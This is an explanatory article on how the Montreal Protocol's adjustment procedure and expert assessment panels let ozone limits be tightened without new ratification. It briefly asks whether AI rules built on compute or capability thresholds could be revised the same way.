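# The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure and assessment panels, and whether AI rules could work the same way

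## What is the Montreal Protocol, and why was it built to be revised?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It now has 198 Parties (the states, plus the European Union, that have joined and must comply with it). The Parties make decisions at a yearly conference called the Meeting of the Parties. At first, the treaty required only a freeze on the main chemicals, followed by a cut by half over about a decade. But it also required the Parties to review the limits regularly with expert advice and gave them a quick way to change the limits. Within a few years, they had turned the cut into a phase-out.

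### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were spread over the ground as a pure gas, it would make a layer about three millimetres thick, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a guide to the science from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). That small amount absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

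Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, poison or corrode, and they were cheap to make, so by the 1980s manufacturers were putting them into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and cleaning electronics with them. The same stability causes the trouble. A gas that reacts with almost nothing and hardly dissolves in rain has no quick way out of the lower atmosphere. It builds up there until air currents carry it into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks the molecule and frees the chlorine. Two reactions then follow:

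Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and is then free to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with some other gas. Bromine does the same and is about 60 times as destructive, atom for atom. It reaches the stratosphere in halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. Chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, such as CFCs and halons, are called ozone-depleting substances.

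Delay is harmful because of how long these gases last. Atmospheric chemists define a gas's lifetime as the time in which about 63% of it disappears or turns into something else, and for the main ozone-depleting substances that time ranges from about one year to 100. If a gas has a 100-year lifetime, about 61% of a tonne released today will still be in the air after 50 years, and 37% after a century. Even if emissions are held constant, the amount in the atmosphere therefore keeps rising until removal catches up. According to UNEP, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere nearly doubled between 1979 and 1995, then fell by only about 15% between 1996 and 2020, although emissions had peaked in 1987.

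The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066, nearly eighty years after the protocol was signed. The US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The immediate cause was an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps the Antarctic air cold. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

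### What negotiators knew in 1987

In 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol was signed, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and deplete its ozone. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also brought in bans. The rest of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and its aerosol makers disputed the science, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. They worked on the phase-out and are open about having supported it.

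Then, in May 1985, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had expected this. Several stations had recorded a loss of roughly 20% in 1981 but had neither published it nor checked with one another. NASA's satellite data on the trend appeared only in August 1986. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, NASA took longer partly because it had contradictory readings from the South Pole, which turned out to come from the wrong channels on the instrument.

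Richard Benedick (2005), who had been the chief US negotiator, told the US Senate that the ozone hole had not settled the science when the treaty was negotiated. The computer models of the time predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Nobody had evidence that more UV-B was reaching the ground, and the measurements that existed showed less. Most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The British team had blamed CFCs but had no proof.

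Scientists had not accounted for reactions on the surface of polar cloud particles, which form only below about −78°C. These reactions turn inactive chlorine compounds into the form that attacks ozone once sunlight returns in spring. In 1987, research aircraft collected the decisive evidence for chlorine's role. Benedick dates the proof to March 1988, six months after the signing.

The economics were uncertain too. In 1987 experts from five countries, assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimated that substitute chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Industries that depended on CFCs still denied that safe alternatives existed, though some large users had begun to change their minds.

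### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments had concluded one ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the British report. It committed them to cooperate on research, monitoring and information exchange and, in general terms, to take appropriate measures, but it set no limits. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect the ozone layer. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed.

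The more useful result of the conference was a resolution that the United States and its allies introduced at the last moment. It authorised UNEP to reopen talks, aiming for a binding protocol in 1987, and to hold a workshop beforehand on the costs and effects of possible controls. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's history of the negotiations. Formal talks began in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

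UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, shows how much was still undecided two months before the signing. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, and part of the draft's title was in brackets because they had not decided whether the treaty would cover anything besides CFCs. One option was to leave halons out and consider them after a scientific review in 1990. Negotiators also had not settled whether the 50% cut would come eight or ten years after entry into force. The review itself, due in 1990 and every four years after that, was not in brackets.

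The final terms are in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's printing of the original treaty. Each Party had to cap its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, at 80% of that level from July 1993, and at 50% from July 1998. Production limits followed the same steps but allowed an extra 10 to 15% of 1986 output, mainly so that producers could supply developing countries. The treaty froze three halons at 1986 levels from January 1992 but did not require cuts. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, Parties also had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside it.

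The treaty gives some developing countries, called Article 5 Parties after the relevant article, later deadlines and financial help. In 1987, a developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person per year. It could delay each step by ten years as long as it stayed under that limit. The financial help at that time was little more than a promise to facilitate aid.

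### How the treaty counts

The limits apply to each controlled substance, meaning a chemical listed in the treaty's annexes. Nobody has to measure what leaks out of a refrigerator. Most of what factories make escapes into the air sooner or later, so the treaty counts at the factory and the border:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Protocol's definition of production excludes any amount that a Party destroys by an approved method. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which incorporates all later changes, also excludes feedstock, a chemical used up in making another. The original definition did not exclude feedstock.

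Because some of the chemicals destroy more ozone than others, each Party multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone loss a kilogram causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. In the 1987 annex, CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a value of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon-1301 has 10.

Take an imaginary country that in 1986 made 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, imported 2,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11. In weighted tonnes:

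- Production: (10,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 14,000
- Imports: 2,000 × 1.0 = 2,000
- Exports: 3,000 × 1.0 = 3,000
- Consumption: 14,000 + 2,000 − 3,000 = 13,000

The freeze holds this country's consumption at 13,000. The limit falls to 10,400 in 1993 and 6,500 in 1998. The country could make the first cut, of 2,600, by giving up 2,600 tonnes of CFC-11, 3,250 tonnes of CFC-113, or some of both, depending on which uses it finds easiest to replace. It could not offset extra halons with fewer CFCs, because the treaty counts the two groups separately. A footnote describes the potentials as estimates, open to periodic revision.

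### Why both sides could accept a modest start

Governments that doubted the science and governments alarmed by it could both sign the Protocol, largely because of the order of its dates. The Parties had to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Of the limits on CFCs and halons, only the CFC freeze began before the first assessment. So a doubtful government had promised, before hearing from the experts, only to stop its CFC consumption from growing. If the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, that government could hope to avoid the 50% cut altogether, because the Parties could vote to cancel the cut in light of the assessments.

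Governments that were alarmed got a cut that would take effect unless the Parties voted to cancel it. Cancelling it required a two-thirds majority of the Parties voting, and that majority had to account for two-thirds of consumption, up from half in the July draft. The preamble also became stronger between July and September. The July draft recognised only "the possibility" that emissions could significantly deplete ozone. The September text dropped that qualification and made the eventual elimination of the chemicals, which had been in a clause about reviews, the treaty's "ultimate objective".

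This account of the bargain is an inference from its terms, and individual governments had other motives, including trade. It fits the lesson that Andersen and colleagues draw from the whole history, "start and strengthen", though they call the first controls "meagre". It also fits the recent discovery of the ozone hole, the largest change in the ozone layer yet observed, which the models had not predicted. A limit based on the models of 1987 could therefore easily be wrong, and a treaty that was hard to change would have left the error in place.

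The Parties can revise the treaty in two ways. An adjustment changes the controls on chemicals already listed, for example by bringing a deadline forward. It binds every Party without ratification, the formal consent that each state must normally give to a new treaty obligation. The Parties try to agree on adjustments by consensus and vote only as a last resort. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a new chemical or duty, and binds only the Parties that ratify it.

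Under the 1987 text, the Parties could cancel the 50% cut or take a chemical off the list. The design was therefore not yet a ratchet, in which limits are revised repeatedly and are expected only to get stricter. The duty to review is still in force, decades after the doubts of 1987. The latest edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has already published its executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

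### Why people concerned with AI look at this case

People who want rules for AI also have to set limits before they know how large the danger is. Their main concern is frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Laws often identify these by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy for its capability. Another method is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which the developer takes on extra duties. Either threshold can go out of date as the technology changes. In a gradual takeoff, where AI capabilities rise over years rather than in one sudden jump, governments have time to notice that a rule has become too weak and tighten it. But they usually let that time pass when changing a rule means negotiating it all over again. The Montreal negotiators set the date of their first review, and a procedure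 for acting on it, before anyone knew what the experts would find.

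## How can a treaty change its members' obligations without ratification?

Each government must approve a treaty amendment at home, often through its parliament. Some governments take years to do this, and some never do. In 2016, the Kigali Amendment added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. HFCs are substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 Parties had ratified the amendment, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and by November 176 had, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Ten years after the Parties adopted the HFC limits, 22 of them, including Algeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had not accepted them.

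Adjustments avoid the wait for ratification because a state that ratifies the Protocol also accepts Article 2, paragraph 9, which lets the Parties jointly change the limits on chemicals already in the treaty.

### From proposal to binding limit

The procedure has six steps, set out in the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*:

1. The Parties base the change on the four-yearly expert assessments. They do not have to follow the experts' advice, and they do not have to wait four years between changes. In the 1990s they adjusted the limits every two or three years.
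2. The Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, sends the proposal to all Parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting the Parties try to reach consensus, which in diplomacy means that no government present formally objects.
4. If every effort at consensus has failed, they may vote.
5. The Depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's authentic text (here the UN Secretary-General), notifies all Parties of the decision.
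6. Six months after that notice, the adjustment enters into force for every Party, including any that voted against it or stayed away. The Parties can set a different date in the decision itself.

The two six-month periods mean that an adjustment normally takes at least a year from the circulation of the proposal. The adjustments that the Parties adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took about fourteen months. Proposals for that meeting had to go out by early June, and most of the changes were due to enter into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The notice therefore went out about two months after the meeting.

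The new schedule becomes binding when it enters into force, but the cuts it requires may not be due until years later. In 1997 the Parties adjusted the controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide, so that industrial countries had to stop making and using it by 2005.

### Who could outvote whom

No adjustment is known to have gone to a vote. The Parties value consensus highly, even when it is hard to reach. They agreed on the Kigali Amendment only after a final session of nearly 24 hours, and the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, quoted in IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs*, praised them for honouring the Protocol's spirit by reaching consensus. When they deadlocked in November 2003 over exemptions for methyl bromide, they called an extra meeting for the following March and settled the matter there. The voting rule may still influence the bargaining, since a government that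 expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle, but this influence is hard to observe from outside.

In 1987 an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the Parties present and voting, and those Parties had to account for at least half of the consumption of the controlled substances. A few countries with high consumption could therefore block any change, no matter how many small countries wanted it. The Parties dropped the consumption test in London in 1990. According to UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, the two-thirds must now include a majority of the Article 5 Parties voting and a majority of the other Parties voting.

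The largest consumers lost their special weight, and developing countries gained a guarantee that the industrial countries could not impose new limits on them. That mattered in 1990, when China and India had not yet joined. The rule now protects the industrial countries more, because about three-quarters of the Parties are developing countries. If 150 Parties vote, 110 of them developing, an adjustment needs 100 votes. If all 110 developing countries vote for it and the other 40 vote against, it has two-thirds of the votes but fails because it also needs a majority of the industrial countries, or 21 of the 40. If half of the developing countries vote against it, at most 95 votes remain in favour, so it would fail even without the requirement for separate majorities.

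As the industrial countries gave up CFCs, the countries still using them would have accounted for a growing share of world consumption. Under the old test, this would also have given them more power to block further cuts.

### What an adjustment can reach

An adjustment can change how much of a listed chemical the Parties may produce or consume, and by when. Often this means replacing a few words. HCFCs are substitutes for CFCs that deplete ozone less, and the treaty caps an industrial country's consumption of them with a formula based on its 1989 consumption. Until 1995 the cap was:

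3.1% of CFC consumption in 1989 + HCFC consumption in 1989

In Vienna, the Parties replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" as the percentage of 1989 CFC consumption used to calculate the cap on HCFC consumption (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). For a country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 500 of HCFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 810 tonnes to 780.

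Adjustments can also deal with bookkeeping. The original treaty set CFC limits for years that ran from July to June. To move to calendar years, the Parties set one limit for the eighteen months from July 1991 to December 1992, at 150% of the 1986 level. Because the period was a year and a half long, this kept the annual limit frozen at the 1986 level.

The Parties can revise the ozone-depleting potentials in the same way, and so change how heavily each tonne counts against a limit. The Kigali Amendment extended this power to the global warming potentials used in the HFC limits. These compare the warming from a kilogram of a gas over 100 years with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. According to UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675. Kigali set no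 separate voting rule for these numbers, so the Parties can change them by the ordinary procedure, with a vote as the last resort. Some HCFCs are listed without a global warming potential and count as zero until the Parties add a value by adjustment. The HCFC values matter because a country's past HCFC use helps determine its starting level for HFCs.

The Parties need an amendment to add a chemical, change a definition, create a new kind of duty, or alter the voting rule. The original 1987 text was less clear about new chemicals. Article 2, paragraph 10 referred to the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty of 1985, but a further clause provided that a decision to add or remove a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the Parties voting had accepted it. That clause could be read as allowing the Parties to add chemicals without ratification, and they deleted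 it in London.

The Parties often use adjustments and amendments together. In September 1997 they adopted both at one meeting. The adjustments were to bind all Parties six months after the United Nations gave notice of them, while the amendment needed ratifications to take effect. Once enough states have ratified an amendment, its limits can be adjusted too. The Kigali Amendment, for example, expressly makes the developing countries' HFC schedule subject to later adjustment. A Party that has not ratified Kigali is presumably not bound by such adjustments, since it never accepted the limits they change.

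### Feedstock as a test case

The hardest cases are changes that would effectively tighten a limit but depend on a definition. The clearest example is feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, which Article 1 excludes from its definition of production.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting solvent, and uses all of it to make other products is counted as producing zero. Some of the chemical may leak in the process, but the treaty's limits do not cover leaks. The Parties cannot solve this problem by tightening the limit, because the limit on carbon tetrachloride in industrial countries is already zero and the factory complies with it.

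Paragraph 9 lets the Parties adjust "production or consumption of the controlled substances", as Article 1 defines those terms. Those definitions exclude feedstock, so the Parties would have to amend Article 1 to bring it under the limits, and the change would bind only those that ratified it. The treaty's history supports this reading. The London Amendment added the feedstock exclusion, and the Kigali Amendment added the duty to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant.

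The Parties do have weaker tools. The London Amendment requires each Party to report how much of each chemical it uses as feedstock, so the Parties can at least see the quantities. They can also adopt recommendations, and Article 2, paragraph 11 permits any Party to impose stricter rules at home. But the quick procedure works only within the treaty's definitions, so for anyone copying it, in AI or elsewhere, choosing what to write into the definitions matters as much as choosing the voting rule.

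### Can an adjustment loosen a limit?

The text does not forbid adjustments that weaken a limit. It lets the Parties decide on "further adjustments and reductions", and the word "adjustments" would be unnecessary if every adjustment had to be a reduction. A lawyer could reply that "further" points towards more cuts, and that the preamble makes the elimination of these chemicals the ultimate objective. But a preamble guides interpretation and does not by itself prohibit anything. The drafters plainly thought in 1987 that weaker limits were possible, since they included a procedure for voting down the 50% cut.

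The Parties have loosened controls by adjustment at least once, on a small scale. Industrial countries had to end HCFC consumption in 2020, except for 0.5% of the starting level, which they could use until 2030 to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. At Quito in 2018, the Parties kept the 0.5% limit but allowed other uses, including in existing fire-protection equipment and rocket engine manufacturing.

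More often the Parties relax the rules through exemptions, which need only a decision of the Meeting of the Parties. The treaty bans most of the older chemicals "save to the extent" that the Parties permit some for uses they agree are essential or critical. The Kigali Amendment came with similar provisions. UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists 34 hot countries that may claim an exemption, at first for four years, for three types of air conditioner where no suitable alternative exists. In the same decision, the Parties told TEAP, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, to review the technology before 2028 so that they can consider giving ten countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, two more years before their HFC freeze.

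The Protocol is therefore a ratchet mainly in practice. Its limits have kept tightening because of the assessments' findings, the spread of substitutes and the need for broad agreement before anything changes. The need for agreement makes it as hard to tighten a lax limit as to relax a strict one.

### Treaties that let a state object

Other treaties also allow changes without ratification, but they let each state opt out. The best-known method is tacit acceptance, which governments use for the technical rules of shipping. Under the 1960 safety-at-sea convention, an amendment needed the explicit acceptance of two-thirds of the members, and none of the amendments adopted from 1966 on received enough. Under the 1974 convention, known as SOLAS, two-thirds of the governments voting in a committee can adopt a change to most of its technical rules, and silence then counts as consent. Members normally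 have two years to object, and never less than one. The change fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends, for everyone except the objectors.

The whaling convention of 1946 gives dissenting members more freedom. Its commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. Members have 90 days to object, and if one does, the others get more time to object too. A change does not bind members that object in time, but it still binds the rest, however many object. When the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, Norway objected, and it still hunts whales commercially on that basis. Japan objected too but later withdrew its objection, and in 2019 it left the convention to resume commercial whaling.

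| Procedure | Majority needed | Whom the change binds |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or else two-thirds with a majority in both groups | Every Party |
| Montreal amendment | Consensus, or else two-thirds | Parties that ratify |
| SOLAS technical rule | Two-thirds | Members that do not object, unless too many object |
| Whaling catch limit | Three-quarters | Members that do not object |

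The Montreal Protocol has its own objection procedure for a side issue, trade in products such as refrigerators that contain the controlled substances. The Parties were to list these products and stop importing them from countries outside the treaty. Under the London text, a list bound only the Parties that had not objected to it. The negotiators therefore knew how to write an opt-out, but they did not include one in paragraph 9.

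A right to object makes a strict rule easier to adopt, because the governments that dislike it most can exempt themselves. But it would have made the ozone layer harder to protect. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere wherever a country releases them, and a large producer that opted out could have expanded its output while the others cut theirs. Without an opt-out, though, a reluctant government has to fight the proposal at the meeting, and other governments may weaken the proposal to get its support.

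### Is consent in advance enough?

Some lawyers see no difficulty in binding a state to a limit it voted against, because on joining the treaty the state agreed to the procedure that produced the limit. Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein supported this view with a broader argument in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2000). They argued that the regular conferences of such agreements resemble international organisations, with their own powers derived from the treaty. On that account, an adjustment is no more unusual than a binding decision of any other international body whose members have accepted its authority.

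The objection is that a state can agree to a procedure without agreeing to its results. A state that ratified the Protocol in 1988 had promised to halve its CFC consumption, and the Parties could later oblige it to stop altogether. Jutta Brunnée argues in *COPing with Consent* (2002) that formal consent still matters but only partly explains why states treat rules as binding. In Brunnée's account, the authority of rules made by treaty conferences also depends on how members make them, including how open the process is and whether the reasons given are persuasive.

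Paragraph 9 meets the objection partly through its narrow scope. A state that joins can see which chemicals the Parties may adjust, and it knows that they cannot add another without its ratification. It also gets six months' notice of each proposal and can take part in the meeting. The Parties' habit of deciding by consensus helps too, but it leaves open whether an outvoted state is bound, because no court or government has to decide that as long as no state is outvoted.

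A government that loses the argument can still ask for an exemption. A developing country can also notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The other Parties must then consider the case before they can start the non-compliance procedure against it. But Article 18 bars every Party from accepting the treaty with a reservation, a declaration that excludes some of its terms.

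A Party's last option is to withdraw from the treaty, which none has done. Article 19 allows this once a Party has been subject to the first CFC limits for four years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice. An adjustment normally enters into force after six months, so a government that gave notice on the day it learned of the decision would still be bound by it for about half a year. After leaving, it would face the treaty's ban on trade in controlled substances between Parties and non-parties.

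The trade ban also puts pressure on states that do not ratify an amendment. Under the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. For HFCs, the ban begins in 2033. It depended on at least 70 states ratifying the Kigali Amendment, and far more have done so.

### How American law receives an adjustment

An adjustment binds governments, but the companies that make and sell the chemicals are bound by national law, so each country needs a way to put the new limit into its own law. In the United States, Congress added one to the Clean Air Act in 1990. The act defines the Montreal Protocol to include any adjustment the Parties adopt and any amendment that has entered into force, so its references to the Protocol cover each new adjustment without a new statute.

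Section 606 of the act turns the adjustment into a rule for companies without another vote in Congress. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a faster phase-out schedule if the science suggests that one may be needed to protect health and the environment, if the available substitutes make one practicable, or if the Parties have changed the Protocol so that it cuts a chemical faster than the act does. The agency must first publish a draft and take public comments, which delays the effect on companies.

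Congress can also keep later adjustments from carrying over into US law. After the Parties agreed in 1997 to phase out methyl bromide by 2005, Congress ordered the EPA to follow that schedule but to be no stricter than the Protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the Parties had later brought the date forward, the treaty would have required the United States to phase out methyl bromide sooner, but the EPA apparently would have had no authority to impose the earlier date.

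The main American court case on the Parties' powers also concerned methyl bromide. Farmers had few good substitutes, and the treaty allows exemptions for uses that the Parties agree are critical. In March 2004 the Parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 tonnes could be newly made or imported and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also decided that countries should take their stocks into account and allow new production only where stocks ran short. The American stockpile seems to have been at least as large as the country's whole exemption, but the EPA still authorised the full 7,659 tonnes and let other users draw on the stocks too. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had broken the Parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which permits exemptions only so far as they are consistent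 with the Protocol.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The court reasoned that the treaty contains no conditions for the exemptions, so the Parties had filled a gap in it rather than interpreted it. It also found that the treaty's clause on critical uses was an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce, and noted that the other Parties had not complained about the EPA's rule when they met again. Treating the decisions as law would have raised a constitutional question, because Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The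 court avoided that question by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

The case did not concern an adjustment, as the EPA and the NRDC agreed and the court recorded in a footnote. Judge Harry Edwards, writing separately, called the holding "precise and limited". Some commentary confuses adjustments with other decisions. Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, argues that the exemption decisions were binding because a sentence in paragraph 9 makes decisions binding on all Parties, but that sentence covers only decisions to adjust. Cotter makes a stronger argument in pointing out that the Clean Air Act forbids any reading of it that would cancel the United States' duties under the Protocol.

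Duncan Hollis, a law professor who had advised the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, criticised the ruling in *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006). He thought the court had overlooked a middle position, in which a decision binds the United States under international law but American courts cannot enforce it. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force. John Knox, another law professor, asked in a comment what the court would do if someone sued the EPA for ignoring an adjustment. The court could hardly call an adjustment a political commitment when the treaty expressly makes it binding, so it would have to face the constitutional problem it had just avoided.

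Adjustments are much safer under the wording of the statute than the exemption decisions were, because Congress named them in its definition of the Protocol and told the EPA what to do when the Parties adopt one. The constitutional worry, if it is sound, applies at least as strongly to adjustments, since they change the limits themselves. It seldom comes up because section 606 has the EPA put the tighter limits into its own regulations. A company that exceeds its quota therefore breaks a rule made by an American agency under an American statute, and no judge has to decide whether the Parties can make law for the United States. That would change if the Parties tightened a limit and the EPA declined to write the rule.

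## What do the assessment panels do, and why did industry experts give them honest advice?

Adjustments must be based on expert assessments, which Article 6 of the treaty provides for. At least a year before each four-yearly review, the Parties convene panels of experts and decide who will sit on them and what they will study. The panels must then report within a year. In *The Montreal Protocol*, Edward Parson (1998) called the treaty the first "adaptive" global environmental regime, meaning that its members keep the same goal but revise their rules as they learn more. Much of what they learn comes from the panels, and many of the panels' experts work for companies that the treaty regulates. These experts repeatedly told the Parties that deeper cuts were possible, even though one would expect them to defend their employers' products.

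### How the panels began

The first review was due in 1990, so the panels had to be at work by 1989, the year the treaty entered into force. Mostafa Tolba, then the head of UNEP, set up four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, at a conference in The Hague in October 1988, before the Parties had held their first meeting. The Parties approved the panels in Helsinki the following May. Tolba later said he had wanted "something for them to chew on when they met", according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's history of itself, *Report of the Task Force on Continuing TEAP Legacy* (2007).

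An intergovernmental group supervised the first assessment but did little of the drafting, and governments did not appoint another such group. The panels have since published their reports without political review. In 1990 the technology and economics panels merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which left the three panels that exist today.

### What each panel does

The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and atmospheric chemistry, drawing on hundreds of scientists. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on which uses of the controlled substances industry can give up, what can replace them and at what cost.

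After each assessment, the panels' co-chairs combine the main findings in a synthesis report. In the 1989 synthesis, the scientists expected chlorine in the atmosphere to double or triple over the next century even if every country kept to the 1987 limits. The effects panel estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would blind another 100,000 people through cataracts and cause 3% more non-melanoma skin cancer, the more common and less deadly kind. The technology panel judged it technically feasible to cut the five listed CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, whereas the treaty required only a 50% cut by 1998. The science and health findings gave governments a reason to make deeper cuts, and the technology finding gave them a figure to aim for.

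The panels also work together between the big assessments. If a Party reports a new chemical that may destroy ozone, the Scientific Assessment Panel estimates its ozone-depleting potential and passes the estimate to TEAP, which reports on how widely industry might use the chemical and what the alternatives are.

TEAP has the most regular work. It writes a progress report every year, reviews governments' requests for exemptions and answers other questions as the Parties raise them. Its answers can be specific. In July 2026, its fire committee projected that the supply of halon 1301, which aircraft still need to put out engine and cargo fires, would run out in about 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will depend on it for at least 50 years.

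### The rules for TEAP

The Parties last revised TEAP's terms of reference in 2012, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* quotes them. TEAP should have about 18 to 22 members, including two or three co-chairs of the panel, two co-chairs for each of its technical committees, and a few senior experts in other areas.

The five committees do the detailed work, and each covers one group of uses: foams; fire suppression; methyl bromide; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Each has about 20 members in principle, and about half of the experts are supposed to come from Article 5 Parties.

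Parties nominate candidates for the panel, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints members for up to four years at a time, with no limit on reappointment. Governments have less control over the committees, whose co-chairs choose the ordinary members after consulting the government concerned. Experts may not represent a Party while serving. They act in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government, company or campaign group, including the one that nominated or employs them.

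The meetings are closed to observers and the drafts are confidential. Outsiders can submit information, and the experts can invite them to speak. Members try to reach consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views. TEAP can attach comments to a committee's report, but the only changes it can make are editorial ones and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept.

Every year, members must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as jobs, shares, patents and consultancies, and say who pays for their participation. They have 30 days to report any important change. A member can keep a commercial secret, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict, because members are expected to hold different views. If talks fail to resolve a conflict, TEAP can vote by a three-quarters majority to exclude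 one of its members from a piece of work.

Finally, TEAP may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans. It can report that industry could cut a chemical by 95% by a certain year, but not that the Parties should require this. In practice, the distinction can be hard to draw. In July 2026, TEAP urged governments to align their rules on PFAS more closely. PFAS are a broad class of fluorine compounds that, on some definitions, includes many halon substitutes. When questioned by the European Union, TEAP replied that it was always "policy neutral" but does consider how policies might affect the switch to substitutes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

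### From a request to a decision

In November 2025 the Parties asked TEAP how much money developing countries would need in 2027–2029 to meet their obligations. This money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries pay into and the Parties refill every three years. TEAP formed a task force, which reported in May 2026 that these countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), a briefing for that year's Meeting of the Parties.

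In July, delegates spent a week in Bangkok questioning the task force about its assumptions. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted it to start from countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum they were allowed. TEAP conceded to Japan that it had been optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the needs TEAP had identified. The delegates eventually agreed on a list of further calculations. allAfrica reported that the task force's new estimate was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

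In Kigali in November 2026, the Parties agreed on a refill of $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That was little more than half of TEAP's lower estimate. In July, Australia and the United States had argued that the previous refill far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the large unspent balance gives that argument some support.

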